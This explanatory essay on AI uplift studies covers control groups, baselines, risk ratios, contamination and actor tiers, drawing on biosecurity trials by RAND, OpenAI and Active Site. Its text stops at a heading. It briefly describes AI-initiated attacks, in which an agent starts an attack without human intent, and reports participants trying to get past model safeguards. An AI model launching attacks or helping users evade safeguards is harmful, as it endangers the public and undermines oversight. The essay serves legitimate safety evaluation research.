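# Human baselines in AI uplift studies, and why they do not fit attacks carried out by AI systems

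## What does an uplift study compare?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much people's performance on a task changes when they have access to an AI model. Some participants work with the model, others work without it, and the researchers compare the results. In AI safety research, the task usually stands in for something harmful. Participants might plan a biological attack, for example, or break into a computer network that the researchers built for the study. Developers use these studies to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and governments use them too.

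The field is small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* ("RCT" stands for randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The 16 studies that came up in the interviews had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven looked at the worst that an attacker might do with a model's help.

### Why ask what a model adds?

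A much cheaper test is to give the model exam questions and count the right answers. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This large increase does not show whether the models made anyone more dangerous. The answers may be in textbooks that a determined person could find in an afternoon, and a person who has a correct answer may still be unable to act on it.

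The error can also go in the other direction. In the institute's early tests, web search and language models often gave users about the same level of information, but the models could also coach users and help them troubleshoot, which a search engine does not do. The models were also frequently wrong, and could leave a novice worse off than before. An exam score does not measure how the coaching or the mistakes affect users.

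Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, has a related gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. The AI Safety Institute's first work on hacking had the same gap. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it divided a cyberattack into small tasks and scored language models against experts on each. It concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, but acknowledged that this rested on expert judgement and that it had not measured how people performed unaided.

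A release decision should depend on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, because withholding the model takes away only that addition. If attackers can do just as well with a search engine, restricting the model burdens honest users and does little to improve safety. The institute therefore described its human uplift evaluations as a comparison with "existing tools such as internet search", and said they were meant to estimate counterfactual impact. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI model, other things being equal.

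### A contested word

Uplift is the change in what a person can do that access to an AI model causes. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes common standards for these experiments, collects the rival senses:

- Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
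- The AI Safety Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks and bad actors.
- The developer Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the paper found no methodological definition in its usage.
- OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it did, in a 2024 document, it meant the improvement of one model version over another.

Under OpenAI's definition, a new model can show uplift in a test with no human participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) limits CBRN uplift to non-experts, defining it as the marginal increase in their ability to plan or execute an attack, relative to using public tools alone. This definition would exclude a trained chemist whom a model made twice as effective.

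*Principles and Guidelines* uses "treatment effect" instead of "uplift", because "uplift" implies improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for the same reason, since some of these studies find no gain from AI, but they keep the label because the field has settled on it. The objection is fair, but a neutral definition that allows uplift to be zero or negative answers most of it.

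### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The statistics behind these studies come from a framework that statisticians call potential outcomes. Take one participant and call her i. Write Y_i(1) for the outcome she would reach with the model and Y_i(0) for the outcome she would reach without it. The outcome might be a grade, or simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. The treatment effect for participant i is then

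Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

Nobody can observe this quantity. If she does the task with the model, her result without it is missing, and vice versa, as *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains. Asking her to do the task twice does not help much, because on the second attempt she already knows what she learned on the first. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses the usual name for this difficulty, "the fundamental problem of causal inference", and adds that averages can still be estimated.

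The way to the average is a piece of arithmetic. For n participants the average treatment effect is

τ = (1/n) × the sum over all i of [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)],

and this equals the average of all the Y_i(1) minus the average of all the Y_i(0). The two averages need not come from the same people. If chance alone decides who gets the model, those who get it are a random sample from which to estimate the first average, and those who do not are a random sample for the second. The people who work without the AI model under test are the control group.

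An invented study with four participants shows the mechanism. Suppose we could see both columns:

| Participant | With the model, Y_i(1) | Without it, Y_i(0) | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dee | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true average effect is 0.5, because the model turns failure into success for two of the four people. A real researcher would give the model to two people chosen at random and see only one result per person. If Ana and Ben get the model, both succeed while Cem and Dee fail, and the estimated effect is 1. If Ana and Cem get it, one person succeeds in each group and the estimate is 0. The six possible pairs give estimates of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which average to the true value of 0.5. So the method doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the effect, but the estimate from one small study can be far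 off. Estimates from larger groups vary less.

If participants had chosen whether to use the model, the motivated and well-prepared ones might all have chosen it, and recruiting more people would not have fixed the comparison.

Even in a randomized study, comparing the groups assumes that every participant in the treatment group gets the same model and that one person's result does not depend on what others received. Paskov and colleagues report that both assumptions may not hold in uplift studies, because developers update models during a study and participants share what they learn. The average effect may also be near zero even when a few people gain a lot, and with catastrophic misuse those few could be the ones who matter.

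### Control and baseline

Paskov and colleagues usefully distinguish "control" from "baseline", terms that writers on this subject often use interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group within a single study, which researchers use to estimate the effect of the model. A baseline is a reference point for judging how large an effect is, or for comparing effects between studies and over time, and it may come from outside the study. A human baseline is based on what people can do, with or without ordinary tools.

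Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 20% complete it with a model. The novices with the search engine are the control group, and comparing the two groups lets researchers attribute the ten-point gain to the model. Now suppose 90% of trained specialists complete the same task. That figure is a human baseline, which helps readers judge how high 20% is but doesn't establish what caused it.

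"Baseline" has a third use, for a measurement of the same participants before they receive the model. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that such a measurement cannot replace a randomized control group. The study by Gupta and colleagues shows why. To estimate what they call generative uplift, help with writing a plan from scratch, they compare separate groups with and without the model. To estimate revisionist uplift, help with improving an existing plan, they compare the plans one group wrote without the model on the first day with the same group's revisions, made with the model on the second day. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so any improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of another day's work, and people usually improve a draft when they return to it.

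### Difference or ratio

Once a study has two success rates, there are two common ways to compare them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the risk difference as the rate under treatment minus the rate under control, and the risk ratio as the first divided by the second. (The word "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually a disease.) The two can give opposite impressions, as a pair of invented results shows:

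| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The model's effect is twice as large on the hard task when measured by the ratio of success rates, but ten times as large on the easier task when measured by the difference. In a thousand attempts, the model would produce 20 extra successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one.

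Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it has no units, which allows comparison between tasks with different scoring, and because lay readers immediately understand "five times better". But the ratio has a low ceiling when the control group does well. If 40% of the control group succeeds, even perfect success with the model gives a ratio of only 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that a safety study should be able to detect, and no model could reach it on a task where more than 20% of the control group succeeds.

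The ratio is unstable when few people in the control group succeed. With 100 people in each group, the hard task above would produce one success in the control group and three in the group with AI, and a single extra success in the control group would halve the ratio to 1.5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, meaning that the model has turned a harmless person into a viable threat. That conclusion seems too hasty for studies of the usual size. If people succeed unaided 5% of the time, a control group of 20 will still have no successes in more than a third of studies. It is safest to report both rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

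### Three choices, and who does the work

Gupta and colleagues say that an uplift study must specify the people it concerns, the information those people have without the model, the scope of the attack, the scoring, and a rule for when an effect is large enough to matter. The rule is applied to the study's result, which depends on three choices.

The first is what the control group may use. It usually gets basic internet access and no AI assistance, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. No control group works without any tools. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so any measured effect of the assistants is in addition to that of autocomplete.

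Researchers must also decide who takes part. A first-year biology student and a practising virologist have very different values of Y_i(0), and a model that helps one a great deal may be of no use to the other. Researchers must decide what counts as success, too. Experts may grade a written plan, or participants may have to carry out a safe stand-in for the task. A model that helps someone write a plan may not help them carry it out.

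A result means little without all three. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a result, in which the researcher names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the counterfactual and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence.

In all of these designs, the participant chooses the aim and takes the actions, and the model helps. This arrangement is so ordinary that few of the papers mention it. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to testing it. They ask for a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone, partly to catch cases where the person merely passes on the model's output. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute put AI agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line, under a separate heading from human uplift.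 *Principles and Guidelines* concedes that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI work together in ways its framework does not anticipate.

In a delegated attack, a person sets the aim and an AI agent carries out most of the steps. In an AI-initiated attack, an AI agent begins the attack without any person intending it. We can still ask what the person behind a delegated attack would have managed alone, but an AI-initiated attack has no human participant to ask this about.

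## What may the control group use?

Participants in an internet-only control group can use the web but no AI model. This control seems an obvious choice now, but one early, alarming test of how chatbots might help an attacker had no control group.

### How the internet became the comparison

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a class at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Each group had one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4, and members could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. It concludes that chatbots will make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as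 scientists credibly identify such agents.

The methods section describes the study more modestly, as a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records. The larger problem is that nobody did the exercise without a chatbot. A fourth group with only a search engine might have found much the same information in an hour, or nothing useful.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, considered it an open question whether language models taught people about dual-use topics any better than search engines did. He thought they might come to do so, because a model can combine many sources, explain a topic at a non-expert's level and raise points that the user didn't know to ask about. An internet-only control group lets researchers measure whether these advantages make a difference.

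RAND ran that comparison with models from the summer of 2023 and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, RAND randomly assigned one team to use only the internet and two teams to use the internet and one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

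The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the plans written without one. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time, so the result is not evidence that the models helped or hurt. None of the plans scored in the range the experts labelled satisfactory.

Walsh (2024), which discussed the limits of such studies, quoted RAND as concluding that language models do not change the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. A study of twelve teams cannot establish that. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with models making plans anywhere from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues themselves suspected that differences between the people on the teams mattered much more than access to a model. One of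 the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, as the control teams were doing.

The report was more careful than the line Walsh quoted. It left open how far the models were from being useful and recommended continued checking. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. RAND's 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest, but later laboratory studies kept its comparison between people with the internet and people with the internet plus a model.

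### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Of the 153, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

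The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The participants received no protocol and no training on the equipment. They had to work out what to do and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

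Hong and colleagues defined "the internet" with unusual care. Members of the control group could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read forums and social media but could not post, comment or vote. They could not use email, messaging apps or chat rooms, because someone might have helped them. Firewalls on the network and laptops blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Participants also had to promise not to study at home.

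The AI group had all of this and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. This removed the refusals that had complicated RAND's comparison. All participants took the same four-hour course in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the course cannot explain a difference in results. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

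The primary endpoint, meaning the outcome that the researchers had fixed in advance as their main measure, was success at all three of the core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it and five of the 76 without. The task-by-task figures come from the paper and from Active Site's own summary:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
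|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Its difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if only people who attended nearly all the sessions (at least 35) are counted, but that comparison is weaker because the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

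The trial was poorly suited to showing whether the models helped people complete the core tasks, its main measure, because far fewer participants succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the AI group. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large, a probability called statistical power. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would mean a success rate of about 12%, was only about 36%.

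Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the result on each task informed the estimates for the others. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold one looks very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had registered in advance.

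How far people got is also some evidence that AI helped. The researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed every step except the final one of molecular cloning. These 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later steps. A model that takes the order of the steps into account gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

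I don't think the result shows that the control group had a poor substitute for a chatbot. More than half of that group succeeded at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor in the lab. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video may be better than text for teaching manual work.

Participants also inevitably knew which group they were in. Paskov and colleagues list this as a standing problem in uplift studies, because people's expectations of AI can affect how they work. Members of a control group may become discouraged if they think the others have a better tool. In this study, the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them, while the AI group came to think less of the help it was getting. Yet the two groups reported similar levels of effort and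 frustration, so there is little sign that the control group gave up.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the control group's result is valuable in itself. People had disagreed for years about how well novices would do in a laboratory without AI, and the trial measured it. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. The actual figures were about half the prediction for the control group and about a fifth of the prediction for the AI group.

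### How hard should the task be?

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group finished, compared with three in the AI group. If four of the ten would have finished with either set of tools, chance would have put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

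Experts also stepped in when a participant was stuck. The label "internet-only" is misleading, because the control group had a specialist in the room. This help may be one reason the task turned out easier than the researchers wanted.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test is one that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise the model has no room to make a difference. The argument is sound but incomplete. Active Site's trial shows that a real effect is just as hard to see when almost nobody in either group succeeds. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested splitting the procedure into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This works better, because a hard task still yields many results and the researchers can see where the model helped.

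They go further and argue that studies of this kind should give up on statistical significance and aim for rich description. A study of ten people can't support much else, but even a rich description of how people used a chatbot doesn't show a developer how many of them would have managed without it.

### What the control leaves out

The comparison does not measure the effect of anything that both groups receive or both go without. This helps researchers isolate the effect of the model, but it also limits the result to attackers whose other resources match those of the participants.

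The ban on posting and messaging in Hong and colleagues' trial denied the control group a source of help that exists on the real internet, where a beginner can describe a failed experiment on a forum and perhaps get an answer the next day. Over eight weeks this could matter a good deal. If a chatbot mostly does what a patient stranger on a forum would do, the trial overstates its effect for anyone willing to ask strangers. But the ban is realistic for a person planning a crime, who has good reason not to post about it, and a private adviser may be most useful to someone who can't safely ask anyone else.

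Both groups were also given a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues say that they left out buying materials and setting up the facility, and that their results do not show whether a participant could have run a whole project independently. The trial also does not show how much a model would help with the omitted steps. The RAND teams, by contrast, planned an operation but did no laboratory work.

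These studies also restrict sources in other ways. RAND's teams could not use the dark web, sources in languages other than English, or printed material, which a determined attacker could get from a library.

The control group also could not use older AI tools, although someone without access to the newest model in the summer of 2025 could still open a free chatbot from the year before. The trial therefore compares several leading models with no language model at all, and does not measure what any one of them added beyond its predecessors. A developer deciding whether to release a new model usually needs the comparison with earlier models.

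### Contamination

Keeping a control group from using AI is hard. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared it with a drug trial, in which patients in the control group will probably be unable to get the drug. But participants in an uplift study can easily open a chatbot in a browser. If control participants do so against the rules, this is called contamination. Paskov and colleagues distinguish it from spillover, in which the control group gets help from the model indirectly, for instance when a participant with access shares the model's output with a friend in the control group.

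A little arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% with it, and that a share c of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as everyone else. The control group's success rate is then

(1 − c) × 10% + c × 20%,

and the measured difference is (1 − c) times the true one. If three in ten cheat, the control group reaches 13%, the difference shrinks from ten points to seven, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5. For a model that helps, contamination makes the study understate how much. In a safety study this is the worse direction in which to be wrong.

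The practitioners suggested several defences against cheating. Researchers can lend out restricted laptops, block websites on the network, keep the groups apart, reward people for following the rules, or monitor the control group and remove anyone who cheats. They can also offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty. But if the people who turned to a chatbot were the ones who were struggling, removing them leaves a stronger control group than random assignment produced.

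Hong and colleagues used separate rooms, loaned laptops and firewalls, and asked about AI use in an exit survey. Four of the 76 people in the control group said they had used AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of their sessions. That comes to about 1% of the control group's sessions, and excluding these four people changed none of the conclusions. The survey can't detect people who cheated at home and didn't report it, but a great many people would have had to do this to hide a large effect.

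Tighter control makes a study less realistic. In a one-hour test in a supervised room, hardly anyone can cheat, but nobody has time to get good at using the model. A study that runs for months in people's ordinary surroundings is closer to how an attacker would work, but the control group can much more easily use tools it isn't allowed.

### When search itself uses AI

In 2023, a researcher could describe the control condition as "internet access" without further detail. Two years later, Hong and colleagues needed firewalls to keep AI out of the control group's internet. The condition still had the same name, but it now meant a version of the web that ordinary users no longer see by default.

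Researchers can leave AI summaries in the control group's search results or remove them, and both choices cause problems. If they leave the summaries in, the control group does better as search engines improve, so the measured uplift of an unchanged model falls from one study to the next. If they remove them, the control group stays roughly constant but resembles fewer and fewer real people. Suppose that novices succeed 10% of the time using the web without AI summaries, 15% with summaries and 20% with a new model. The new model's risk ratio is 2 against the web without summaries and 1.3 against the web with them. Both figures are correct, but a reader told only that the model was "compared with internet access" cannot tell which control group the study used.

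*STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition of uplift studies as measuring a model's effect relative to "status quo tools", with internet search as the example. This does not settle what the control group may use, because search engines now answer questions with language models. A researcher who allows status quo tools has to allow some AI, while one who allows only internet search in the older sense has to exclude it. When the definition was written, both readings may still have led to much the same control.

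STREAM's checklist is more helpful, although it covers benchmark tests of models, not uplift studies. Under it, developers who report a human baseline should describe who took part, how participants were recruited, what was done to get their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. An uplift study could meet the same standard by publishing a dated list of what its control group could and could not use. Hong and colleagues published such a list and gave a reason for each entry.

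The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed that researchers state which earlier tool or way of working the model replaces, and that the field agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings, so that results from different studies can be compared. The standard sets would need regular revision, and each revision would prevent comparison with earlier results unless some studies used both the old and new versions.

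### What other controls would measure

Paskov and colleagues found that controls already vary. Some studies allow only basic search, and others give the control group a human expert or different software. Each choice answers a different question, and the same finding of "no difference" can be comforting under one control and alarming under another:

| The control group gets | The comparison measures | If both groups do equally well |
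|---|---|---|
| The web without any AI | What AI models add in total | The models add little to what was already online |
| The web with AI summaries | What a chatbot adds to present-day search | The chatbot adds little, but search may already add a lot |
| An older or freely available model | What the new model adds to its predecessors | Withholding the new model achieves little |
| The same model with its safeguards on | What the safeguards prevent | The safeguards do not work, or there was nothing to prevent |
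| A human expert to consult | Whether the model can stand in for an expert | The model may be as useful as an expert |

The older model is the natural comparison for a decision about a single release. But if every developer makes only this comparison for every release, a large total increase can go unnoticed. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3 over the one before, no single step looks serious, but together they multiply the rate by about 3.7, from 2% to more than 7%, for example. One practitioner called this the "boiling frog" problem. A control group without any AI guards against it, as does a baseline frozen at a past date, which some company policies use.

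More studies should compare help from a model with help from a human expert. Much of the worry about novices is that a model could give them guidance they would otherwise need from a trained accomplice, and a control group limited to the internet tests this only indirectly. Such a study would be demanding to run because experts differ and their time is expensive, and a finding of "no difference" from a small sample would again be hard to interpret.

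Ideally a study would include several of these controls at once. Righetti writes in his essay for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and that most of this was fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly simple. The number of participants is the tighter limit. If the trial had divided its 153 participants among four groups, each would have had about 38 people, and two or three in each would have completed the core tasks at the control group's success rate.

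## Whose ability is the starting point?

A control group's results depend on what its members know and which tools they may use. Researchers therefore sort possible attackers by skill and resources into classes called actor tiers, and recruit people to represent one tier.

### Why uplift differs between tiers

Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs ten skills and fails if any one is missing. A novice has two of them, a trained biologist has nine and a state team has all ten. A model can supply each missing skill with some probability p, independently of the others. Someone who lacks k skills then succeeds with probability p^k:

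| Chance that the model supplies a missing skill | Novice (lacks eight) | Biologist (lacks one) | State team (lacks none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% | 100% |

A mediocre model helps the biologist a lot but the novice hardly at all. Once models are good, further improvements help the novice most. The state team always succeeds, so a study that measured only the team's success rate would find no uplift from any model.

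Real people differ in more than the number of skills they lack. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In the example, p would be higher for them. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. States may gain little relative to their high starting ability, but even a modest gain could matter more because they have the staff, data and laboratories to use it. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each group, because a result from one group is weak evidence about the others.

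### Where studies draw the lines

Definitions of a novice usually limit laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) wanted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, but relied on self-reports, which are a loose filter. One participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work when working without a model.

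Other definitions set a minimum. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) defined "students" as people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Some groups have both a minimum and a maximum. One example is the biologists Anthropic recruited to test Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (2026), which is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

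| Group | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Novices on written tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | None stated | Little experience of complex biological experiments |
| Novices on coding tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | A technical background and experience with the programming language Python | Little experience of complex biological experiments |
| Students (OpenAI) | One university biology course | None stated |
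| People with a "basic technical background" (Anthropic) | For example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | None stated |
| PhD-level biologists (Anthropic) | A doctorate in biology | No expertise in biological weapons or defence |
| Experts (OpenAI) | A PhD and professional laboratory experience | None stated |

Where a study draws these lines affects its results. OpenAI's students were older and better educated than it expected, with a median age of 25, and it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general from them. "Novice" also covers people with very different starting abilities. A programmer who knows no biology could run software that a literature graduate could not install, and both count as novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

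Anthropic has also defined tiers by the level of ability people would reach with a model's help. An earlier version of its safety policy described a model raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 asks instead whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Under this wording, the team may already have money, equipment and competent scientists, and only the rarest expertise is missing.

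### Experts and students with GPT-4

OpenAI's study, now mainly of historical interest, was an early attempt to measure two tiers side by side. It recruited 50 experts and 50 students and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to only the internet. Each participant answered five written research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which group had written it.

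With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, a measure of whether the answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it.

None of the gains was statistically significant in OpenAI's main analysis, but this depended on how OpenAI accounted for the number of comparisons. Five outcomes, five questions and two groups give 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and would lower it to 0.001 for 50 comparisons. According to a footnote, the gain in accuracy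 would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* (2024) wrongly took the result as a finding of no effect. The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are. OpenAI also argued that conventional tests are designed mainly to limit false alarms, while in a safety study a missed danger may be worse. The footnote doesn't make the result a positive finding either, because anyone who looks at many outcomes and then picks the one that passes will find effects that aren't there. Naming a single endpoint in advance, as Hong and colleagues later did, avoids this dispute.

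The experts' measured gain was three times the students', but OpenAI warned against comparing the two groups. The students' unexpected level of education is one reason for caution, but the difference in models is a stronger one. Only the experts received a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a similar error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the less restricted model or chance.

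### Novices with newer models

Zhang and colleagues gave novices much better models and much more time. Ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on long coding problems, most of them on a single problem under one condition. Participants could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They did all of the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

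Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. The study reports adjusted accuracy of approximately 5% without models and "over 17%" with them, which is about three and a half times as high and still a large effect.

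The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, they scored 28%, against 5% for novices with only the internet. The exception was a long virology problem, where the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers had given every human participant the key scientific paper for that problem, and finding it was perhaps the step where a model would have helped.

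Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three, including the virology test, where experts had scored 22%. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology techniques, with 33% against 25%. These comparisons favour the novices because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. The experts also worked without AI, so their scores do not measure how much a model would have helped them.

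The main result comes from only ten participants' answers to about 200 written questions, so the study is better evidence about the range of questions models help with than about the range of people they help. Zhang and colleagues also report, from an analysis of participants' notes, that about 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

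### When the person holds the model back

The models often did better alone than novices who had models to consult. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 61% and the novices 42%. Many participants would apparently have done better by giving the whole question to a good model and copying its answer.

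Participants' notes suggest that checking the models' answers may have lowered their scores. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Checking is sensible if the person can recognise a correct answer, but a novice often can't, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one that sounds more plausible. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

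Some of the gap may have other causes. The models working alone answered through standard testing software, while participants typed their own questions into a mixture of stronger and weaker models. The models also weren't ahead on every test. Scores were almost identical on a test about human pathogens, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The exam result is weak evidence that the novices contributed something, because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using the exam early.

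Even with these reservations, the person was often the limiting factor on the written tests. The study measured how much help novices got from the models, which was less than the models could have given. This kind of uplift can grow without a new model, as people learn to ask for complete answers and stop overruling them. In a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', though, copying a perfect answer would not have been enough to succeed.

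### Biologists with doctorates

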